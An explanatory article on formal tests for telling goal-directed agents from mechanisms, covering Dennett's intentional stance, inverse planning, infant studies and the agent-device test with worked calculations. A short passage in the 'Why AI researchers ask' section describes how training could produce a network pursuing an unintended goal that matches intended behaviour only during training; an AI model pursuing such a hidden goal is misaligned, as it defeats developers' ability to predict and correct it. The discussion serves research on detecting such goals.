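# Formal tests for telling agents from mechanisms

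## The question the tests are meant to answer

An agent is a system whose behaviour can be explained by a goal. For example, a mouse runs down a passage to get the cheese at the end. A device is a system that an observer can describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that the same physical laws hold in a volume of space with a person in it and in one without, and treats what the difference is as an open question. Formal tests of agency are attempts to answer that question in terms of probability and causation, precisely enough that two people who start from the same assumptions get the same result.

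*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) begins with three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and neither description is much simpler than the other. The computer example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play well even without searching through future moves. Describing it as a mechanism takes a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Describing it as an agent that wants to win at Go is far shorter, even though the network only reacts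 to the board, so an agent in this sense need not deliberate.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, developed the idea behind such examples by describing three ways a chess computer's opponent could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent starts from the machine's physical state and traces the effects of each input through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle but would be extremely laborious, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will not answer. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the materials and relies on what the parts are designed to do. An opponent who has the program can follow its instructions to find the reply. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the program too, assumes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate,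 winning pieces) and certain information about the board, and works out the most rational move.

Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. A design-stance prediction fails if a part malfunctions, and an intentional prediction also fails if the program is badly designed and misses the best move. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

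Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This seldom yields a single prediction. A chess position typically allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are any good, and the stance narrows the prediction to those. Formal versions keep this feature by using a goal to assign probabilities to actions. They also simplify, as when Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and compare only agents with devices.

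Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether agency is a fact about the system or about whoever is watching it. In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement without mentioning a belief or a desire. They would see people the way engineers see thermostats, which raises the question of whether people would then really have beliefs. Dennett replied that the choice of stance is free but its success or failure is an objective matter. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But without the intentional stance they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, and this pattern is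 real whether or not anyone looks for it. The dispute continues, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible.

### Why a fitting goal proves so little

If predictive success is the criterion, the standard has to be demanding, because everything acts as if it wanted something. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

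Any system can be described as pursuing a goal. Economists and computer scientists represent a goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For any system, we can define a function that gives 1 if the system does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. No other behaviour could score higher. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that merely twitches on the ground, whose twitching is optimal under a function of this sort. An even simpler function gives zero to every outcome. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under this function, because they all score zero.

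The tailor-made function singles out one behaviour, but the observer must already know that behaviour to write the function, so it predicts nothing new. The observer can write the constant function without that knowledge, but it rules out no behaviour. Ng and Russell met the problem in 2000 when they tried to infer goals from behaviour, a task now known as inverse reinforcement learning. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this "degeneracy" as a key issue throughout.

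Fixing the goal beforehand does not help if the observer can still choose which beliefs to attribute to the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that an observer can always attribute to a system the belief that it will fail in its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. This belief makes the behaviour rational without explaining it, and the paper's framework gives no way to rank it below a more natural belief.

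Dennett's answer to the lectern was that the story adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and he had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. A formal test needs a rule that excludes such stories. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two. The first lets the utility function depend only on variables other than the system's own actions, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese but not which way it turns. The second penalises complicated utility functions. Neither rule excludes a constant function, which depends on no variables and is as simple as a function can be. A constant function can be ruled out by assuming that an agent acts as randomly as its level of success allows. An agent indifferent between all outcomes would then act purely at random, so any steady preference in the behaviour is evidence against a constant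 function. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* names maximum-entropy models, which build in this assumption, as a case where constant rewards no longer explain all behaviour.

### The shared vocabulary

The tests use a few terms, and an example from MacDermott and colleagues illustrates most of them. A mouse starts in the middle of a short passage. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

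A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its actions given what it has observed. Two examples are "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" and "always go left". A trajectory is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs: cheese left, mouse left; cheese right, mouse right; cheese right, mouse left. Unlike a trajectory, a policy also covers situations that never came up. If the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the first policy has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. "Always go left" has an expected utility of 0 if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

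Many problems involve a series of choices, each affecting the next. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by a set of states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for being in each state. Given the present state, earlier states and actions don't affect what happens next. For example, the mouse might be in a corridor of five squares, with cheese on the rightmost one and a slippery floor that makes one step in ten leave the mouse where it was. The state is the mouse's square, the reward is 1 on the cheese and 0 elsewhere, and the best policy is to go right from every square. From the middle square, the mouse reaches the cheese in 2/0.9, or about 2.2, steps on average. If the mouse cannot tell which square it is on and can only smell the direction of the cheese, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision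 process, or POMDP, and the mouse must act on beliefs about where it is.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Suppose that in ten runs of the original experiment the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times and away twice. If it follows the 0.8 policy, that exact sequence of moves has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067. If it moves at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, roughly a seventh as much. An observer uses Bayes' rule to combine these likelihoods with prior probabilities, held before seeing the data, to get posterior probabilities, held afterwards. If the observer thought the two hypotheses equally probable at the start, the posterior for the cheese-seeking policy is 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.00098), or about 0.87. If the observer gave cheese-seeking a prior of only 0.1, the posterior is about 0.43.

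A causal graph distinguishes causes from correlations, which probabilities alone cannot do. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the mouse, arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that lead into it. In the runs where the mouse with the 0.8 policy goes left, it gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, because it mostly goes left when the cheese is there. If an intervention pushes the mouse left on every run, it gets the cheese half the time, because its move no longer depends on the cheese's position.

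An experimenter can intervene on a rule as well as on a variable. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. Replacing his lawn with grass that needs less water changes the rule linking watering to greenness, and Mr Jones may well water less as a result. A mechanism variable represents such a rule. In this example, one represents how the grass responds to water and another represents Mr Jones's watering policy.

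### Why AI researchers ask

Much of the recent work on these tests comes from concern about trained neural networks. A developer adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network scores well on a chosen measure, but does not choose how the network achieves that score. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training may produce a network that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal may differ from the intended one while leading to the same behaviour during training. Suppose that every training maze has its exit behind a green door. A network that seeks exits and a network that seeks green doors will score alike until they are put in a maze where the green door is not the exit. There, the network that seeks green doors will navigate competently to the wrong place, whereas a network with no goal, only a stock of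 reactions, may just get lost. Developers who could tell these cases apart beforehand would know what sort of failure to prepare for.

### An early test, and four later ones

Computer scientists wanted a test of agenthood well before this worry arose, because in the 1990s people were calling all sorts of software "agents" and could not agree on a definition. *The Agent Test* (Huhns and Singh, 1997) proposed a thought experiment instead, in which someone adds a second copy of a supposed agent to its system. The program passes if it then behaves differently in a way that reflects some awareness of the copy. Slowing down because the two programs now share a processor does not count.

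The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a network of programs that track moving vehicles from sensor data, passes the test because a new sensing program helps the others confirm or discard their tracks. Mail daemons and spreadsheets fail. Some programs that fetch web documents for a user also fail, because a second one repeats the first one's work and leaves the user with two copies of everything. *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, by Huhns and Singh, gives a fuller version of the test. This version compares the set of all histories that could unfold with one copy present to the set that could unfold with two. The tester looks for a difference in resources that bear on the task, and must check that a change in the environment alone could not have produced it.

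This test measures sociability, and a system can pursue goals without being sociable. A chess program that plays superbly but does not respond to a second copy running beside it fails the test, although chess programs are Dennett's standard case for the intentional stance. Huhns and Singh offered the test as a filter, not a definition. It was ahead of its time in one respect, because its result depends on what would happen if someone changed the situation, and a record of past behaviour cannot settle that by itself.

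Four later kinds of test deal with goals and beliefs directly. The agent-device test takes a trajectory and a set of candidate goals and devices, and returns the probability that the trajectory came from an agent. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, takes a policy and either a utility function or a set of variables the system might be trying to affect, and returns a score for how much better than chance the goal predicts the policy. The adaptation test takes the results of interventions on a system and its surroundings, and returns a yes or no on whether the system's policy would change if its actions had different effects. The search for a belief interpretation takes a system's internal states and the rule by which inputs change them. It returns a map from those states to probability distributions under which the changes obey Bayes' rule, if one exists.

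## How people infer goals from movement

People judge whether something has a goal without any formal test, often just from how it moves. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1940s. One precise account, Bayesian inverse planning, uses much of the same mathematics as the agent-device test. This research also matters for every later test, because a natural way to check a test is to compare its results with people's judgments.

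### Animated shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and the couple escape while the first man smashes up his room in a rage.

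Another 36 students, told to treat the shapes as people, largely agreed about their characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the "house" to hide or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel traced these judgments to how the shapes moved. Sudden impacts look like a fight. The small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they arrive, move about and leave together. The large triangle seems strong more because it drives the small one back against a wall than because of its size.

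Descriptions in terms of goals are appealing partly because they are concise. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their outline of the film, explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. Referring to goals shortens the description of the film, much as referring to the aim of winning shortens the description of AlphaGo's policy network.

### What infants expect

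Adults might see goals in moving shapes only because they have spent years watching people, so psychologists test infants to find out how early the ability appears. They show an infant the same event repeatedly until its attention drops, then show it something new and time how long it looks. They interpret longer looking as a sign that the infant did not expect the new event.

In one such animation, a ball jumps over an obstacle to reach another ball. Once infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the obstacle and showed the ball either making the same jump or going straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although infants who tracked only the ball's movement should have looked longer at the straight path, which was less familiar. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, found this in 12-month-olds, and Csibra, Gergely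 and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, found it in 9-month-olds. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that the effect disappeared in a control condition where the ball made the same jump but the obstacle had stood behind it from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose.

These infants seem to apply what Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call the principle of rational action: an action serves to bring about a goal by the most efficient means available. The principle connects an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, so an observer who knows any two can infer the third. It resembles the rationality assumption in Dennett's intentional stance but involves no beliefs or desires.

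Infants can work out a goal they never see achieved. In another of the animations Csibra describes, a big ball follows a small one, goes round a pair of barriers when the small one slips between them, and leaves the screen without catching it. Twelve-month-olds then saw what had happened off screen. When the small ball stopped, they looked longer if the big ball went past it than if the big ball stopped beside it. Wagner and Carey (2005) repeated the experiment in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, with a control for the total amount of movement.

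Some of the evidence comes from imitation rather than looking times. Most 14-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead will later do the same. But if the adult was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, only a minority copy her. The others seem to have understood that she used her head because her hands were busy.

Simpler explanations could account for the jumping-ball result. Infants might know only that things head straight for a goal unless something is in the way, or they might learn during the experiment that this ball jumps just high enough to clear whatever is in front of it. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested these possibilities on three groups of 20 infants. One group watched a red ball with eyes and a smile jump over barriers of different heights, always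 by the same margin. The ball then met a much lower barrier and made either a low jump or a needlessly high one. Both paths are curved, so a rule about straight lines cannot distinguish them. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. For another group, the barriers always stood beyond the goal, out of the ball's way. These infants did not look longer at the high jump (11.2 seconds, compared with 12.8 for the low one), so a preference for high or fast movement cannot explain the first group's result.

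The remaining group is the most interesting for telling agents from devices. These infants watched the ball make pointless jumps, with the barrier out of its way, and then saw it face a barrier for the first time. They had no evidence that the ball was efficient and no chance to learn how it dealt with barriers. They still looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds against 10.2. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants start with a general expectation that agents minimise cost, and still apply it in a new situation after seeing an agent behave wastefully. It is less clear what infants count as a cost, since they may have compared only the lengths of the paths and not the effort involved.

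By 14 months, infants also expect groups to act efficiently. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed 32 infants animations of agents working together. The infants looked longer when each agent's own action was efficient but the combination was wasteful, so they were judging the efficiency of the pair rather than of each agent.

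### Inverse planning, step by step

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle of rational action into a calculation. The calculation starts with ordinary planning, which goes from a goal to actions. Until the agent in their mazes reaches its goal, it receives a penalty of 1 for moving along a row or column or standing still, and √2 for moving diagonally. This is a Markov decision process with penalties in place of rewards. For each square and each possible goal, a planning algorithm works out the total penalty the agent can expect if it makes a given move and then continues towards the goal. The value of the move is minus that total.

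Real agents don't always choose the best move, so the model makes better moves more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at high values it almost always takes a best move. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference, from actions to a goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

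Suppose an agent on an open grid of squares can step north, south, east or west, with a penalty of 1 per step. Goal A is four squares east and four squares north of the start. Goal B is six squares due east. The observer considers the two goals equally likely and sets β to 1.

A step away from a goal adds 2 to the total cost compared with a step towards it, because the agent must also undo it. A wasted step is therefore e⁻², or 0.135, times as probable as a useful one. An agent heading for A has two useful steps, north and east, each with probability 1/(2 + 2 × 0.135), or 0.44. An agent heading east to B has only one useful step, with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 0.135), or 0.71, and each of its other steps has probability 0.10. The observer sees the agent go east, east and north.

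| Step | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | – | – | 0.50 |
| East | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| East | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The steps east count against A even though they are perfectly efficient ways to reach it. An agent heading for A could equally well have gone north, whereas an agent heading for B had only one good option, so those steps were more likely if the goal was B. The step north outweighs both because it would be a waste for an agent heading for B. The conclusion is stronger if the observer assumes a more reliable agent, which means a higher β. With β = 3, the same three steps give A a probability of 0.98, because a wasted step is then much less likely to happen by chance.

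### Rival models of a goal

Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be erratic, she might have changed her mind, or she might have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. They built a version of inverse planning for each possibility. In the single-goal model, every deviation from the shortest path is noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent has a small probability of switching goals after each step, an idea that also appears in the agent-device test. In the subgoal model, the agent can visit another place on the way to its final goal. For comparison, they added a rule of thumb with no memory, in which the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards.

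Three experiments compared the models with human judgment. In the first, 16 people watched animations of a small circle moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the circle "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same agent and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation of each model with people's average answers.

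| Task | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal during the journey | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does almost as well as the changing-goal model in the first row because most of the animations are easy: the circle heads for something, and any sensible method gives the same answer. The two methods differ when the circle goes round a wall that has a gap in it. At one point its latest moves fit A and B equally well, so the rule of thumb rates them about the same. People rated A nearly twice as likely, because a circle heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. They used the route not taken as evidence, as inverse planning does.

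The prediction task has the same problem as tailor-made utility functions, because with enough subgoals an observer can explain any path, even a series of random wobbles. Bayes' rule limits this because complicated goals start with lower prior probabilities. A subgoal becomes the better explanation only if the detour is long, or if the agent passes through the same place from several starting points. People's predictions followed this pattern closely. The changing-goal model did worse because random goal switches on one journey are little help in predicting the next.

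No model matched people's answers best in every task. Baker and colleagues tuned settings such as β to fit those answers, although they cross-validated the correlations to guard against overfitting. They suggest that people choose the kind of goal to attribute as well as the particular goal. To support this, they calculated how probable the animations were under each model, without using anyone's answers. In all three tasks, the model that made the animations most probable also matched people's answers best.

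### The missing alternative

In the main experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The models make the same assumption, dividing all probability among possible goals and assigning none to the possibility that the object has no goal.

In the worked example, the calculation would give goal A a probability of 0.64 even if the "agent" were a dry leaf in a draught. A fuller calculation would include the leaf as a rival explanation. If the leaf drifts in all four directions with equal probability, the path east, east, north has a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016. The path's average probability under the two goals is 0.067, so the goals explain it about four times as well. But if the draught blows the leaf east with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1, the path has a probability of 0.049,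 nearly as high as the average under the two goals.

This leaf moves almost exactly like an agent heading east to B. The observer can tell them apart only after something pushes them off course. When both are one square north of the direct line, the agent steps back south with probability 0.44 and the leaf with probability 0.1. The infant experiments worked in a similar way, since removing the obstacle distinguished a ball that was trying to get somewhere from one that just jumped.

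Baker and colleagues recognized the gap and proposed a model with two levels. The upper level would classify a movement as intentional action, the movement of an inanimate object, or the movement of a living thing without intentions. The lower level would choose a specific explanation of that kind, such as a particular goal. This was still work in progress in 2009. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to inferring whether one agent is helping or hindering another, which again assumes that both are agents.

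### Human judgment as a standard

A formal test can't be validated just by checking that it calls something an agent whenever people do, because people see agents too readily. Heider and Simmel's cardboard shapes had no goals, yet 33 of 34 viewers described them as living things. One could argue that the viewers correctly recognised the intentions of the experimenters, who had moved the shapes to depict a fight and a chase.

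That defence is much weaker for another group of 44 students, who saw the film backwards. Nobody had planned the reversed sequence as a story, but all but two of the students again saw human actions in it. Their stories also varied far more. One viewer saw a prisoner and his executioner, another a husband and wife quarrelling over a child. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has argued that people over-attribute purpose to many things besides moving shapes. Young children, for example, say that rocks are pointed so that animals won't sit on them.

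A correlation of 0.97 with human judgments supports the claim that people reason roughly as inverse planning describes, but it cannot show that the things they reason about have goals. A formal test that matched people's judgments perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

The main reply is that attributing goals often works. People do it all day to anticipate one another, usually successfully, and Dennett's stockbroker example shows how much an observer can miss without it. Baker and colleagues' finding about the animations gives this some support, because people favoured the kind of goal that best explained the behaviour. Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may judge movement through space especially well because they plan their own movement nearly optimally. If so, human judgment would be more trustworthy for a person crossing a room than for a market or a neural network.

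But if successful prediction justifies attributing a goal, prediction is also the better thing to measure. An observer can watch part of a system's behaviour, predict the rest by assuming a goal, and compare the result with the best prediction made without one. Attributing goals to the triangles helps only to the extent that a viewer who believes they are fighting can predict their next movements better than chance.

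## Bayesian comparison of agent and device explanations

Unlike inverse planning, the agent-device test also considers explanations that involve no goal. Orseau and colleagues divide the prior probability between goals and rules that mention no goal, then use Bayes' rule to determine which kind of explanation better predicted what a system did.

### Two mixtures

An observer seldom knows which rule a device would follow or which goal an agent would have, so the bare word "device" or "agent" doesn't give a trajectory any particular probability. Orseau and colleagues get round this by averaging. They take a set of possible devices, each of which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next output given everything that has happened so far. Each device d has a prior weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the recorded outputs, supposing that the system is a device of some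 kind, is the weighted average

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d × d(outputs | inputs)

This average is the device mixture. The agent mixture, M_g, is the same kind of average, taken over goals instead of rules. For each goal, a planning algorithm finds the best actions at each step, and the agent takes one of them except when it makes an occasional error.

Averaging automatically penalises an explanation that could have fitted anything. If 100 equally weighted devices each predict a different path with certainty, each path has a probability of 0.01 under the mixture.

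The observer starts by giving agents and devices a probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues present devices as a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance. But a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" doesn't describe what the system is made of, so it is arguably closer to the design stance.

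### The likelihood formulas

An agent in this model has an error rate, ε. At each step it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several are equally good, and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining actions. All errors are equally likely, whereas in inverse planning costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The observer doesn't know ε and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging over these values gives an exact formula. If T⁺ of the T steps in the trajectory were best actions for a goal, then

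P(trajectory | goal) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺) × (one factor per step)

Here C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The factor for each step is 1 divided by the number of best actions if the agent took one of them, and 1 divided by the number of other actions otherwise. The agent mixture averages this probability over the goals.

The devices in the experiments react to a context, such as "wall ahead, last move up". Within each context, a device has some fixed probability of taking each of the A available actions, and the observer treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. Suppose that context c came up T_c times and that the system took action i on T_c,i of those occasions. The context then contributes

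(A − 1)! × T_c,1! × … × T_c,A! / (T_c + A − 1)!

and the device likelihood is the product of these contributions over all contexts.

With four possible actions, the device model gives the first action in a new context a probability of 1/4. If the system repeats that action each time the context returns, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. When there is only one best move, the agent model starts by giving it a probability of 1/2, which rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on after a run of best moves. The device model has to learn the right response separately for each context, while a goal that predicts well in one part of a maze continues to predict well in the rest of it.

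### Ten steps worked through

Suppose a system makes ten moves in a maze, with four possible actions and four candidate goals. Each move is the single best one for goal A and is not among the best for goals B, C or D.

Under goal A, the trajectory contains no errors and has a probability of 1/11. Under each of the other goals, all ten moves are errors. If those goals also have one best action at each step, each move contributes a factor of 1/3, so the trajectory has a probability of 1/11 × 1/59,049. These goals add almost nothing to the average, so the agent likelihood is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44.

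The device likelihood depends on the route. If the system goes straight up a corridor, the context in the device model never changes (empty cell ahead, last move up), and the system takes the same action ten times. The device likelihood is then 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286, and the probability that the system is an agent is (1/44)/(1/44 + 1/286), or 0.87.

Suppose instead that the route winds, so that five contexts occur twice each, and the system repeats its action whenever a context recurs. Each context contributes a factor of 3! × 2!/5!, or 1/10, so the device likelihood falls to 1/100,000. The agent likelihood is still 1/44, so the probability of an agent rises to 0.9996. The system was equally efficient on both routes, but the winding route is better evidence of an agent because a rule needs five separate entries to reproduce it, while the goal stays the same throughout.

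The formula also handles the constant utility function, under which every action is best. An agent with that goal would choose evenly among the four actions, so the ten moves would have a probability of 1/11 × 1/4¹⁰, about one in 11.5 million. The same reasoning covers an example from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so the goal of reaching the hole predicts its moves no better than chance. A utility function tailored to the trajectory is harder to handle. It makes every recorded move the only best one, so only a low prior weight can count against it.

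### Six paths through a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a yellow triangle in a simulated maze with four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The triangle can move up, down, left or right. Each of the four candidate goals is to reach a different balloon. A device can react only to its own last move and to the cell in front of it, which may be empty, a wall or one of the balloons. This gives 24 contexts, and there are about 280 trillion possible rules that assign one move to each context.

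The table gives negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the trajectory's probability under each explanation. A lower figure means a better prediction. If one explanation's figure is lower by d, the trajectory is e^d times as probable under that explanation as under the other.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
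| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 26.09 | 43.33 | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Machine-read copies of the paper can show 20.09 and 45.55 for the wall-following path. These differ by 25.46, but the paper reports a gap of 17.24 between the two explanations, which is exactly the difference between 26.09 and 43.33. The device figure for circling, 18.01, looks like a small misprint. A loop of four moves, repeated for 25 steps, gives 18.08 in the device formula, which, unlike 18.01, fits the paper's reported gap of 19.40. Neither correction affects the result.

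The slow route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, with a gap of 11.49 compared with 6.85. The posterior measures evidence, not efficiency, and the slow route contains many moves, most of them good. If the triangle never walked into a wall, 15 of its 30 extra steps took it away from the balloon and the other 15 regained the lost ground. The formula compares each move with the best moves from the triangle's present position, so only the 15 moves away count as errors. That is an error rate of 23 per cent, whereas the best-fitting rate for the random path was about 60 per cent.

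Someone watching the wall-following path might say the triangle wants to avoid walls. This goal was not on the list, but adding it would probably have made little difference. In open space most moves avoid walls equally well, so the goal does not favour any of them, whereas the rule predicts that the triangle will keep going straight.

For random movement, the test gives a device a probability of 0.92, even though both explanations fit the moves poorly. Giving each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would produce a negative log likelihood of 138.6, which is better than either explanation achieves. The test assumes that the system is an agent or a device and divides all the probability between them, so it can strongly favour one poor explanation over another that is slightly worse. An observer should therefore look at the likelihoods as well as the posterior.

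The equal priors matter most when the gap is small. For example, the direct route favours an agent by odds of about 940 to 1, but an observer who expected only one object in a thousand to be an agent would end up with a probability of about 0.49 that the object is an agent.

The agent model also has more information than the devices, since it plans with a full map of the maze while a device senses a single cell. A device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon would be a much stronger alternative to the agent model on the direct route, because "go where the sensor points" is a short rule.

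These experiments show little more than that the formulas give sensible answers in simple cases. They use only six paths, and the experimenter steers the triangle, which, like Heider and Simmel's cardboard shapes, has no goal of its own. Orseau and colleagues chose behaviours whose classification seemed clear and found that the test classified them as expected. They suggest comparing the test's results with human judgments in future work.

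### Changing goals

Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of goal, as Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model does, by using a technique from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, used it to combine several methods of predicting a stream of bits. An ordinary weighted average of the methods predicts nearly as well as the best single method, but their switching prior averages over sequences of methods, so it predicts nearly as well as the best sequence, provided that the sequence has few switches. The same prior over sequences of goals describes an agent that sometimes changes goals.

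After step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a new one from the list. Switching becomes less likely over time, so never switching adds little to the negative log likelihood. Over 60 steps, the probability of keeping the goal throughout is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 59/60, or 1/60, which adds only 4.1.

Suppose instead that the system spends 20 steps moving towards goal A and the next 40 moving towards goal B, and that each move is the only best move for its current goal and wrong for the other. A switch after step 20 replaces a factor of 20/21 with 1/21, so the probability of switching at that point and no other is 1/60 × 1/20. Choosing A first and B second from the four goals multiplies this by 1/4 × 1/4, so the whole sequence of goals has a prior probability of 1/19,200, which adds 9.9 to the negative log likelihood. The switching prior does not combine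 well with the exact average over error rates, so Orseau and colleagues average over 50 fixed rates instead, which can add up to 3.9 more. The total is under 14. Without switching, the best explanation is that the agent wanted B all along and made 20 errors, which gives a total of about 63.

In the experiment, the corresponding figures were 30.30 with switching and 92.14 without. The device explanation scored 64.49, between the two, so the result depended on the switching prior.

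The switching prior penalizes explaining a path by adding goals. A switch after step 50 adds about 5.3 to the negative log likelihood, and treating a move as random adds 1.4, so a new goal has to explain about four otherwise random moves before the switch improves the score. The comparison is slightly uneven because devices can't switch, so a single table of responses would have to cover a machine that followed one rule for a while and then another.

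### Including every computable rule

Four balloons and 24 contexts are enough for a toy maze, but for a general test Orseau and colleagues propose a device mixture that contains every rule a computer program can express, with more weight on simpler programs. Under the Solomonoff prior, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, a program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the same prior in terms of sequences, where the probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer, fed with coin flips, prints output that begins with that sequence.

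Under this prior, if some program describes the system correctly, the mixture's negative log likelihood in bits exceeds that program's by at most the program's length. A long enough trajectory therefore outweighs any initial bias against the correct rule.

However, the prior includes every program, including a planner that takes a description of a goal and works out the best action at each step. A planner with a goal written into it is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. Adding a planner of fixed length, say c bits, therefore turns an agent into a device, much as a translation program of fixed length lets one universal computer imitate another in the invariance theorem. The device mixture is then at least 2^−c times the agent mixture, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1.

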